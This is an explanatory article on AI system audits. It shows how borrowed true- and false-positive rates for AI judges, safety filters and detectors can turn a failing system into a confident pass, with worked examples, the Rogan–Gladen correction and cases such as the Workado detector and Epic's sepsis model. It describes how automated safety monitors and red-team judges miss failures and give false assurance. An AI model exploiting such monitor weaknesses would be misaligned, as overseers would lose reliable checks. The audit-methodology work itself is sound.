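# How external error-rate estimates affect the validity of AI system audits

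## What is an external error-rate estimate, and what does an audit use it for?

An external error-rate estimate is a figure that an auditor uses for how often something goes wrong, but did not measure on the system under audit. Examples include a content filter's accuracy as published by its maker, a research group's benchmark results for a grading model, and another team's report of how much of the space of possible attacks it has covered. Auditors borrow such figures because measuring them afresh takes expert labour, which is slow and expensive. How much harm a wrong figure can cause depends on how the audit uses it.

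### What an audit asserts

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues describe an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technology and claims by a qualified party, so that others can trust that the stated facts are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on AI system audits, sets three conditions for a proper audit: an independent auditor, a recognised standard, and an evaluation of the whole system. But most audits in the review lacked an external, independent auditor, and fewer than 5% of the studies referred to an established standard.

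An audit usually relies on a specific test, which usually yields a rate. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) note in *ASSERT*, a Microsoft paper, that researchers and other stakeholders use such rates to compare systems and to decide whether to deploy one. The audit can then make the narrow claim that the failure rate θ, the true share of outputs or decisions that break the standard, is below a tolerance α.

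Four kinds of system or procedure are common in these audits. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as text written by a person and text written by a machine. A safety filter is a classifier that screens what users send to a model, or what the model produces, and blocks what it classifies as forbidden; *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "guardrail models". An AI judge is a language model that decides whether another system's output is acceptable, often by following a written rubric. Red teaming is a deliberate search, by people or programs, for ways to make a system fail. Its usual result is an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts judged to have produced a forbidden output. An AI judge or a classifier often does this judging, so a classifier can be the system under audit, the auditor's measuring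 instrument, or both in the same audit.

### Counting errors

Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 outputs from a chatbot. Human experts read all of them and find 80 real failures. An AI judge then labels the same 1,000 outputs, with these results:

| | Judge flags it | Judge lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failure | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Acceptable output | 46 | 874 | 920 |
| Total | 106 | 894 | 1,000 |

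The failure rate θ is 80 in 1,000, or 8%. The judge catches 60 of the 80 real failures, so its true positive rate t (sensitivity, in medicine) is 75%. It also flags 46 of the 920 acceptable outputs, so its false positive rate f is 5%. The flag rate q, the share of all outputs that the judge marks as failures, rightly or wrongly, is therefore 106 in 1,000, or 10.6%. The difference t − f, known as Youden's J, is 0.70 here. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose flags carry no information.

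Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which here is 60 of 106, or 57%. It depends on how common failures are as well as on the judge. If only 20 of the 1,000 outputs were failures, the same judge with the same t and f would raise about 15 correct flags and 49 false ones, and its precision would drop to 23%. Vendors like to advertise accuracy, but accuracy can be high even for a judge that catches no failures. This judge is right on 934 of the 1,000 outputs, or 93.4%, while a judge that never flagged anything would be right on 92%.

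In a real audit, the experts do not read everything, so the auditor sees only the bottom row, 106 flags and 894 passes, and has to work out the 80 failures from it. This is simple arithmetic if the auditor knows t and f. Without them, many evaluators treat the flag rate as the failure rate, a habit that Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, call "blind trust". Blind trust is itself a kind of error-rate estimate, because it implicitly assumes that t is 100% and f is zero.

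That assumption clearly fails when two judges reach different results on the same material. Fogliato and colleagues had several models judge the same 120 conversations with GPT-5.5 for deception. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 80% of the conversations compliant with the policy and Grok 4.3 judged 95% compliant, so at least one of them has error rates well above zero. Similar totals don't show that judges are accurate either. GPT-5.5's overall result as a judge was within two points of Opus 4.7's, yet the two disagreed about 26 of the 120 conversations.

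Judges can also err in opposite directions. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested eight evaluators on 1,040 responses to red-team attacks, 48 of which a human annotator had marked as successful attacks. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 missed 3 of the 48 and wrongly counted 20 other responses as successes. The classifier from HarmBench, a red-teaming benchmark, missed 21 and wrongly counted 6. Only one person labelled the responses, so these counts compare the classifiers with one explicit reading of harm, not an agreed truth. Even so, an auditor who corrected one classifier's flags with the other's error rates would get a badly wrong estimate of how many attacks succeeded.

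### Wrong passes and wrong fails

Feng and colleagues treat certification as a hypothesis test. The auditor presumes that the failure rate is at or above the tolerance, and passes the system only if the data are strong enough to reject that presumption. An audit is valid if a system that breaks the standard has at most a small, stated probability of passing, say 5%. The audit's power is the probability that a system that meets the standard passes. An auditor who fails every system has a valid audit with no power, so neither property is enough alone.

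Financial auditors have long worked with the same pair of errors. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of PCAOB, the US board that oversees auditors of public companies, gives an example with a tolerable deviation rate of 5% and a sample of 60 items. If the auditor finds no deviations, the risk that the true rate is above 5% is acceptably low; with two or more, it may be unacceptably high. If the true rate were exactly 5%, the chance of finding no deviations in 60 items would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. But a rule that requires 60 clean items has modest power, since a control with a true deviation rate of only 1% would pass about 55% of the time.

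The PCAOB standard also explains why the two errors deserve different treatment. After a wrong fail, the auditor ordinarily does more work and reaches the right conclusion, so the audit is less efficient but still effective. A wrong pass does not prompt this extra work. It gives false assurance, meaning a pass, or an interval that looks safe, for a system whose true failure rate exceeds the tolerance. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a developer may shelve a good model after a wrong fail and never test it again. Feng and colleagues count that as a real loss, but they still build their test around a limit on wrong passes because a wrong pass can put an unsafe model into use.

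All of this assumes that the examiner recognises a failure on seeing one. PCAOB classes the risk of not doing so as nonsampling risk. An auditor who does not recognise the misstatements in the documents has an ineffective procedure, even after examining every item. If an AI judge that misses a quarter of failures and raises no false alarms grades the 60-item test, a system with a 5% failure rate will show no failures about 10% of the time instead of 4.6%. PCAOB expects planning and supervision to make nonsampling risk negligible, but supervision does not stop a judge from missing failures, so the auditor has to find out how many it misses and allow for them.

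### Where outside figures come from

The most visible source of these estimates is the vendor. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to an April 2025 complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content, roughly a coin toss. The complaint also alleged that the underlying model had been trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic writing. A detector can do well on essays and still fail on blog posts, so a vendor's figure may be wrong for the buyer's purpose even if the vendor didn't make it up.

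Many other error-rate estimates come from benchmarks and laboratory tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, wrote *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators who reuse existing tests. The Network asks them to check an AI judge against human judgements on a representative sample. Published checks often fall short of that. Of 49 healthcare studies in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 used no human experts to validate the judge and another 21 used between one and four. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a common routine in which researchers collect expert ratings on a convenience sample, typically give no reason for its size, and discard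 the ratings once the judge has passed the check.

An error rate taken from another study also depends on the definition of an error used in that study. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Twenty-three gave none, 23 adopted one from earlier work, and 18 left the definition to the evaluator model. An auditor who uses a judge's t and f from such a paper also adopts the definition behind them, possibly without having seen it in writing.

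Other figures come from calibration. A calibration set consists of cases that have both a trusted label and the judge's verdict, so the auditor can count t and f directly, as in the table above. The resulting estimate is the auditor's own if the cases come from the system under audit, and external if they come from an earlier version of it or from a different model that the same judge graded. Reusing old cases saves the expense of new human labels, but the system may have changed since. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or its surrounding software and as users change their behaviour.

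Once a system is in use, its users file complaints, appeals and bug reports. Dividing the number of reported errors by the number of decisions gives an apparent failure rate, but it counts only errors that someone noticed and reported.

Finally, red teams produce coverage figures, which describe how much of the range of possible attacks or failures their testing has reached. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. Coverage depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use. A coverage figure therefore reflects the particular team and set-up at least as much as the system.

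### Premise, planning value or claim

An audit can use the same error-rate estimate in very different ways. The estimate is a premise when the auditor uses it to calculate the verdict. In the example with 106 flags, suppose the tolerance is 5%. An auditor who knows that t is 75% and f is 5% calculates that there were 80 failures in 1,000 and fails the chatbot. If the auditor instead takes f from a benchmark on which the judge raised more false alarms, and uses 9%, they attribute about 88 of the flags to false alarms and calculate about 24 failures, a rate of 2.4%. The chatbot then passes even though its true failure rate is 8%, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error.

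A premise can be a range instead of a single number. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) restrict t and f to ranges and estimate them together with the failure rate. They build the ranges from human labels, but their method also accepts information "from external sources". A tight range that excludes the true value biases the estimated failure rate, so external information still affects the verdict, though it constrains the estimate less than a single number would.

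An error-rate estimate used for planning helps decide how much to sample or where to look first, but it is not used in the verdict. The PCAOB has auditors consider the likely rate of deviations when they choose a sample size for testing a control. An auditor who expects almost none may test only 60 items and pass the control only if none of them deviates. If the true rate is 1%, this rule will fail a sound control nearly half the time, but the maximum chance of a wrong pass is unchanged. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) reports a more severe test of the same idea, in an audit of mislabelled data where predicted error probabilities guide which items to check. The researchers deliberately distorted the predictions, in some runs reversing them for the whole audit. The statistical guarantee still held because the method fixes its predictions before each result is known. Bad predictions reduced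 the savings in labelling effort, especially early on.

A figure can also be the claim that the audit tests. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), lists whether a system's performance is "as claimed" among the questions for an AI audit. In the Workado case, the vendor claimed 98% accuracy and the testers measured 53%. An audit of this kind is meant to detect a wrong figure, and it can do so if the testers have their own evidence. If they check the vendor's accuracy with an AI judge and take the judge's error rates from another source, the audit again relies on an external figure as a premise.

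The danger therefore lies mainly with wrong premises, because they can turn a fail into a pass. A wrong planning value wastes money or reduces statistical power, and an audit can catch a wrong claim and report the error as a finding. The same estimate can be a claim in one use and a premise in another. Workado's 98% was a claim when testers checked the detector, but it would be a premise for anyone who used the detector to report the share of a website's product reviews written by machines. Audit reports often give readers little help in telling which role an estimate has. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems and found that only 12 stated any of their assumptions, and none did so comprehensively.

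## How does a wrong error rate produce a wrong verdict?

When t or f is wrong, the calculation from flags to failures usually still gives a believable number. In a new example, a chatbot fails on 8% of its outputs and the tolerance is 5%, so the correct verdict is a fail. The AI judge flags 70% of the real failures (t = 0.70) and 2% of the acceptable outputs (f = 0.02). The auditor doesn't know either rate and borrows t = 0.95 and f = 0.05 from a benchmark.

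### From flags to failures

Real failures make up a share θ of all outputs, and the judge flags a share t of them, which contributes tθ to the flag rate. Acceptable outputs make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the judge flags a share f of those, which contributes f(1 − θ). The flag rate is the sum:

q = tθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (t − f)θ

So a chatbot that never failed would still have a flag rate of f, and each extra percentage point of failures raises the flag rate by t − f (Youden's J) percentage points. In the example, the flag rate q is 0.02 + 0.68 × 0.08, or 7.44%. Out of 10,000 outputs, the judge flags 744, including 560 of the 800 real failures and 184 false alarms.

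Solving the same equation for θ gives the conversion the auditor needs:

θ = (q − f) / (t − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in the *American Journal of Epidemiology* as *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They wanted to estimate how common a disease is from a test that makes mistakes, and they showed that the frequency of positive tests is "a bad estimate". *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) traces the correction's denominator to an 1884 paper by C. S. Peirce on the success of predictions and a 1950 paper by W. J. Youden on rating diagnostic tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to AI judges.

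The correction is useful when labels are scarce, because the labelled cases can contain a very different share of failures from the system under audit. This is possible because t describes the judge on failures only and f describes it on acceptable outputs only. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested this by changing the mix of good and bad answers in the calibration set. The correction's average error stayed under 0.7 percentage points, while the method the paper itself proposes was off by as much as 14. But the correction adjusts only for a change in how common failures are. If t and f are taken from somewhere else and either rate is different there, the correction does not account for the difference, which is why *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* requires unbiased accuracy estimates "for the given application".

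### A confident wrong pass

With the borrowed figures, the auditor calculates a failure rate of (0.0744 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or 2.7%. The auditor now attributes about 486 of the same 744 flags to false alarms, when only 184 were false alarms. If the borrowed t were right, the other 258 flags would be 95% of all failures, so the auditor estimates 271 failures when there were 800.

The auditor then adds an interval for sampling error. The standard error of the flag rate is √(q(1 − q)/n), where n is the number of outputs judged, and dividing it by J gives the standard error of the corrected estimate. With 10,000 outputs, the 95% interval runs from about 2.1% to 3.3%, entirely below the tolerance, so the chatbot passes. The right figures would have given a wider interval, 7.2% to 8.8%, because the judge's real J is 0.68 rather than the borrowed 0.90. The borrowed figures therefore make the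 chatbot look safer and the estimate look more precise than they are.

Judging more outputs makes this worse. The auditor uses the borrowed figures in a test designed to pass a system at the 5% tolerance no more than 5% of the time. The last column below gives the chatbot's chance of passing that test.

| Outputs judged | 95% interval at a flag rate of 7.44% | Chance of a wrong pass |
|---|---|---|
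| 100 | 0% to 8.4% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% to 4.5% | 73% |
| 10,000 | 2.1% to 3.3% | over 99.9% |

With 100 outputs, the interval is wide enough to contain the true 8%, but with 1,000 it is not. The interval reflects only sampling error, and a larger sample reduces that without reducing the error in t and f. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, prove that as the number of cases grows, the corrected estimate converges to the true rate plus a fixed error. They also simulated four AI agents and corrected all four agents' results with a single pair of judge error rates. The 95% intervals contained the true success rate only 1.6% of the time.

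### The pass mark moves

The same mistake looks different if the auditor never calculates a failure rate at all. As long as t is greater than f, the flag rate rises in a straight line with the failure rate. Feng and colleagues use this to turn a test of θ against the tolerance α into a test of q against

f + (t − f)α

This is the highest flag rate that passes, before any allowance for sampling error. With the judge's real error rates, it is 0.02 + 0.68 × 0.05, or 5.4%, and the chatbot's flag rate of 7.44% is well above it. With the borrowed error rates, it is 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 9.5%, and the chatbot's flag rate is well below it.

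The audit report will still give the tolerance as 5%, but with this judge, a flag rate of 9.5% corresponds to a true failure rate of 11%. The auditor has in effect more than doubled the tolerance without meaning to, and any chatbot that fails less than 11% of the time will pass if the sample is large enough.

The pass mark can be written as αt + (1 − α)f, where α is the tolerance. At a 5% tolerance, an error of one percentage point in t moves the mark by 0.05 points, and an error of one point in f moves it by 0.95. The borrowed t is 25 points too high, which raises the mark by 1.25 points, while the borrowed f is only 3 points too high but raises it by 2.85. The weights depend only on the tolerance, so an auditor can calculate them before judging any outputs.

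### Why the false positive rate matters most

The corrected estimate is just as lopsided. Differentiating (q − f)/(t − f) with respect to t gives −(q − f)/(t − f)², and since q − f equals Jθ, this simplifies to −θ/J. Differentiating with respect to f gives −(t − q)/(t − f)², and since t − q equals J(1 − θ), this simplifies to −(1 − θ)/J. So the estimate changes by

- −(1 − θ)/J for each unit of error in f, which is −1.35 in the example
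- −θ/J for each unit of error in t, which is −0.12 in the example

When failures are rare, nearly all outputs are acceptable, and f applies to all of them. In the example, f applies to 92% of outputs and t to only 8%.

These slopes hold for small errors. For errors of any size, the theorem by Ameur and colleagues gives the exact gap between the corrected estimate and the truth. If t′ and f′ are the borrowed figures, the gap is

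[θ(t − t′) + (1 − θ)(f − f′)] / (t′ − f′)

For the chatbot this comes to (−0.0200 − 0.0276) / 0.90, or −5.3 points, and the 3-point error in f accounts for more of it than the 25-point error in t. If the auditor corrected only t, the estimate would be 3.8% and the chatbot would still pass. Correcting only f would give an estimate of 5.8%, and the chatbot would fail, as it should. Even if the auditor then assumed a t of 100%, the estimate would be 5.6%.

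The important figure, the false-positive rate f, can rest on very little evidence, as a medical example shows. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common HIV was among pregnant participants in an East African survey. Twelve of 225 tested positive on a rapid test, or 5.3%. An earlier validation study had used the same kind of test on 221 people with HIV and 32 without, and one of the 32 had tested positive. That puts f at 3.1% and the corrected estimate at 2.4%. If none of the 32 had tested positive, the estimate would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been below zero. One more missed infection among the 221 would have changed the 2.4% by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. The paper's standard error includes the uncertainty about both error rates and, at 3.7 percentage points, is larger than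 the estimate itself. An auditor who copies the 3.1% from a published table and treats it as exact leaves out that uncertainty.

Both slopes are negative, so overstating either rate lowers the estimated failure rate and can give false assurance. Understating either rate raises the estimate and can fail a sound system. Suppose the same judge grades a better chatbot that fails 3% of the time, and flags 4.04% of its responses. An auditor who takes f to be zero estimates a failure rate of 5.8% and wrongly fails the chatbot. An auditor who uses the right f but an understated t of 0.40 gets 5.4% and also wrongly fails it.

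A developer who wants a judge to look good will tend to report a high t and a low f. Overstating t lowers the estimated failure rate and understating f raises it, so the two errors can cancel. If the auditor of the first chatbot had borrowed t = 0.95 and f = 0, the estimate would have been 7.8%, almost exactly right. That would have been luck, because the errors cancel only when the true failure rate is about 7.4%, and the auditor does not know the true rate. For a chatbot that fails 20% of the time, the same figures give an estimate of 16.4%. Overstating f is more dangerous. It may feel cautious because it gives the judge less credit, but it leads the auditor to dismiss real failures as false alarms.

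### Why a weak judge magnifies every error

J is in the denominator of both slopes, so a small J makes every mistake bigger. This is because the flag rate hardly changes with the failure rate when J is small. Suppose one chatbot fails 5% of the time and another fails 8%. Their flag rates are 2 points apart with a J of 0.68, but only 0.6 points apart with a J of 0.2, where a small error in f is enough to confuse the two.

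Suppose a weak judge has t = 0.30 and f = 0.10. The chatbot that fails 8% of the time then has a flag rate of 11.6%. An auditor who takes f to be 0.11, one percentage point too high, estimates a failure rate of 3.2% and passes the chatbot. With the better judge, the same one-point error gives an estimate of 6.6%, and the chatbot fails the audit. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) derives the same division by J for auditors who grade a new version of an agent using error rates measured on the old one.

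As J shrinks, sampling error grows in the same way. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the variance of the corrected estimate scales with 1/J², so halving J roughly quadruples the number of cases needed for the same precision. An auditor can reduce sampling error by adding cases, but has no comparable way to reduce the error from a wrong t or f.

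Small values of J occur in practice. Fiedler found values from 0.09 to 0.67 for two AI judges that graded two models' answers to mathematics and biology questions. At 0.09, the correction multiplies errors by about 11. The interval around that value ran from −0.06 to 0.25, so the judge may have been no better than chance on those answers. The corrected intervals for the model's accuracy covered most of the range from 0 to 100%. If t and f are equal, the correction cannot recover the failure rate, because the flag rate equals f whatever the failure rate is.

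An interval that wide is useless, but it reflects the real uncertainty, and nobody would pass a system on it. The more serious problem arises when the auditor grades with a weak judge but corrects the results using a strong judge's J. The correction then divides by, for example, 0.90 instead of 0.09, which makes the interval too narrow.

When t is low, uncertainty about f alone can change the answer substantially. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, reviewed an automated quality check on an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, and found that it caught roughly a fifth of the problems that human reviewers confirmed. They had not measured its false positive rate, f, so they tried several values. If such a check flags 10% of cases and catches 20% of failures, the true failure rate is 50% when f is zero and 33% when f is 5%. They offer these numbers only as an illustration,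 partly because they measured the catch rate on recurring patterns of failure, while the formula needs a rate for individual cases.

### When the estimate falls below zero

The correction gives a negative failure rate, which is impossible, whenever the flag rate is lower than the auditor's assumed f, and a rate above 100% whenever the flag rate is higher than the assumed t. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for epidemiologists, warns that such results are "not consistent with assumed sensitivity and specificity values". If t is greater than f, the judge flags at least a share f of everything it sees, so a flag rate clearly below f means that the assumed f is too high for this material.

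*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) reports an example of this problem in a study of language models that recommend products and films. A model failed when it recommended a title that was not in the shop's or site's catalogue. An AI judge decided whether each title was in the catalogue, and a human annotator checked 201 of its decisions. Based on the judge's decisions, four models had failure rates of 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7% on a catalogue of films. After the Rogan–Gladen correction, three of the four rates were below zero.

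Ravikumar blames the scarcity of labels, since only three of the checked films were missing from the catalogue. That is a fair complaint about t, but t does not determine whether a corrected rate is negative. According to the published error counts, the judge made one mistake on the 43 checked films, rejecting one of the 40 that were in the catalogue. That one mistake puts f at 2.5%, which leaves only the model with a flag rate of 2.7% above zero after correction. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result for all the catalogues, although the correction gave usable figures of 44% to 65% on a catalogue of toys, where about half the recommendations were failures.

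A slightly negative estimate can also come from sampling error alone. If a system never fails, the flag rate in a sample will land below f about half the time, even when the auditor has f exactly right. So the auditor has to compare the shortfall with the standard error before concluding that the borrowed figures are wrong. Lee and colleagues cut their intervals off at 0 and 1, which is reasonable when t and f come from suitable labels. But when the figures are borrowed, an audit report that prints a negative estimate as 0% hides a sign of bad inputs and shows a perfect score instead.

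A positive estimate does not show that the borrowed figures fit. The auditor in the main example got 2.7%, which looks ordinary. With t borrowed at 0.95, any f between 2.8% and 7.4% would have passed the chatbot without producing a negative estimate. Only an f above 7.4% would have made the estimate negative and so revealed the problem.

### Leaving out the correction

An auditor who distrusts all outside figures might prefer to report the flag rate as it stands. But that is blind trust again, with t = 1 and f = 0. The gap between the flag rate and the true failure rate is then

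(1 − θ)f − θ(1 − t)

which *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates when Not Accounting for Test Sensitivity*, a review of COVID-19 antibody surveys, uses to work out when the uncorrected rate is good enough. It is good enough at any prevalence if the test is right at least 99% of the time both on people with antibodies and on people without. If only f is that good, the uncorrected rate is reliable only when the condition is rare.

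In the main example, false alarms add 1.84 points to the flag rate and missed failures subtract 2.40. The result, 7.44%, is close to the true 8%, and the chatbot correctly fails. The uncorrected rate would therefore have been much more accurate for this auditor than the borrowed figures were, but only because the two errors happened to be of similar size. Lee and colleagues show that an uncorrected rate is too high when the true rate is below a certain point and too low when it is above. For failure rates that point is f/(1 − t + f), or 6.25% with this judge. If the tolerance were 10% and the chatbot failed 11% of the time, the flag rate would be about 9.5%, and an auditor with a large enough sample would wrongly pass the chatbot.

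The correction makes little difference near the crossing point but can make a large one far from it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge's t was 87.1% and its f was 3.2%, which puts the crossing point at about 20%. Pairs of AI reviewers agreed about 20% of the time, and the correction changed that by less than one point. Pairs that included a human had uncorrected agreement rates of only 5% to 8%, and correcting a rate of 5% for these error rates lowers it to about 2%.

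An uncorrected rate can be badly misleading, as with the ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automated check that decides whether the agent passes flagged none, but a human analyst who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, and ignored the AI judge's quality scores. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the check still failed none of them. No choice of t and f could have corrected this, because a flag rate of zero gives a corrected rate of −f/J, which is at most zero.

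## Why do error rates differ between the place of measurement and the place of use?

A tool's t can change between samples because it is an average over the failures in a sample, and another sample may contain different failures. Irwig, Bossuyt and colleagues (2002), in *Designing studies to ensure that estimates of test accuracy are transferable*, warned that a medical test's accuracy can vary significantly between settings even when researchers evaluate it well. People often treat t and f as fixed properties of a tool, which is partly right because t does not depend on how common failures are in a sample. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, a 2021 teaching article, tells readers to consider sensitivity (t) and specificity (one minus f) "inherently stable measures of test performance for all intents and purposes", and leaves the exceptions to more advanced texts.

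### The mix of easy and hard cases

Suppose a safety filter catches 95% of blatant violations, such as step-by-step instructions for making a weapon, and 55% of subtle ones, such as the same information worked into a short story. On a benchmark where 80% of the violations are blatant, its overall catch rate, t, is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 55%, or 87%. On a chatbot where only 30% are blatant, the same filter has a t of 67%.

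That difference can change an audit's verdict. If the chatbot breaks the standard in 6% of its outputs and the filter's false-positive rate, f, is 2%, the filter flags 5.9% of all outputs. An auditor who corrects this figure with the benchmark's 87% detection rate estimates a failure rate of 4.6% and passes the chatbot at a 5% tolerance.

An earlier filter can also shift the mix. Suppose it has the same catch rates as the second filter, and the two filters' misses are unrelated within each type. It lets through 5% of the blatant violations and 45% of the subtle ones, which turns an 80/20 mix into 31/69. The second filter then catches only 67% of the remaining violations. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* makes a similar point about combined medical tests, whose joint sensitivity depends on how far they detect the same kinds of patient.

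Medical researchers call this dependence on the mix of cases the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, trace the idea to a 1978 paper by Ransohoff and Feinstein, who observed that clinical studies can misrepresent a test by including too narrow a range of people. Many diseases are a matter of degree. Diabetes, for example, means blood glucose above a certain threshold. A small measurement error can easily misclassify someone near the threshold but rarely someone far from it, so the test's error rates depend on how many people are near it.

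Usher-Smith and colleagues showed that a test's error rates depend on who is tested, using simulated populations in which 20% of people had the disease. When everyone's values clustered around a single average, sensitivity was 85% and specificity 95%. When the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%. Researchers can get such groups by recruiting patients from a hospital and healthy people from somewhere else. A benchmark that combines obvious violations with obviously harmless text overstates accuracy for the same reason.

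Acceptable cases vary too, which matters more for an audit because the estimate is so sensitive to f. Suppose the filter flags 1% of plainly harmless outputs but 20% of harmless outputs that resemble violations, such as advice on what to do after an overdose. If these lookalikes make up 5% of the chatbot's harmless outputs, f is just under 2%. On a benchmark that raises their share to 25% to make the test harder, f is 5.75%. If the chatbot's true failure rate is 8%, an auditor who uses that figure with the correct t of 87% estimates a failure rate of 3.7%, less than half the true rate.

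Workado's detector of AI-written text is an example of cases changing between measurement and use. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway trained the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts written half by people and half by ChatGPT. They tested it on academic text, on other text and on a mixture, and published all the results. Workado took an external estimate, the students' 98.3% accuracy on academic text, and used it to advertise a product for marketing copy, which it also promoted for text from Bard, Claude and GPT-4.

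On non-academic text, the students' best accuracy was 74.5%. The FTC press release gave the accuracy as 53%, but the complaint shows that this figure is t, the share of AI-written texts that the model detected (53.2%). The model therefore missed nearly half of the AI-written texts. If the 74.5% and 53.2% came from the same test, and half the texts in it were AI-written, f was about 4%, so the model rarely flagged human-written text.

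On a website where AI wrote 40% of the product reviews, a detector with those error rates flags about 24% of the reviews. An auditor who assumes that the detector is right 98.3% of the time on both AI and human text would correct that figure to 23%, little more than half the true share.

The FTC approved its final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado must have evidence for any claim about effectiveness, which the FTC says in *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) must be "sufficient in quantity, quality, and timeliness". Workado must also describe the evidence on its web pages within a day of making a claim, so a buyer should be able to check what kind of text a figure came from.

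### The site and its practices

A tool's error rates can also depend on how an organisation works. Epic Systems, which makes health-record software for hospitals, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic described the model's performance with the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported an AUROC interval of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites.

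External validations, which began to appear in 2021, were much less favourable. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and reported a value of 0.65. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reported that individual validations ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

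One likely reason is that the sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). A prescription often means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so how well it predicts sepsis depends on how early and how freely a hospital's doctors prescribe antibiotics.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with or better than Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86.

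But a similar AUROC doesn't imply similar error rates. For each health system, Wong and colleagues found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Score needed for t = 60% | f at that score | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 4.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 6.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | 3.5% |
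| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 1.8% |

All four had fine-tuned the model on their own patients, and f still varied fourfold. An auditor who applied MetroHealth's error rates to the model's flags at Michigan would estimate the prevalence of sepsis there at about 26%, when the true figure was 4.1%. Applying Michigan's error rates to MetroHealth's flags would give an estimate far below zero.

Wong and colleagues attribute the variation partly to differences between patients and partly to differences in hospital routine. The model did better where more of the sepsis began before admission, and worse at large referral centres with complex patients. The model also cannot score patients reliably in their first hour without a complete blood count, and hospitals differ in how quickly they run one. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, which removed 30%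 of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If those cases count as misses, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory, instead of 60% at both.

### The threshold and the size of the search

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. A lower threshold raises both t and f, so a published pair of error rates describes the classifier at only one threshold. In facial recognition, the error rates of a single program can differ widely from one threshold to another.

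British police use an algorithm from the company Cognitec to compare photographs of unknown people with the custody photos in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes an official test of that algorithm, with searches run against about 180,000 photos. In the table, t is the share of searches that found a person who was in the database. The other columns give f, the share of searches for people not in the database that returned a match.

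| Threshold | t, all | f, all | f, white people | f, Asian people | f, Black people | f, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
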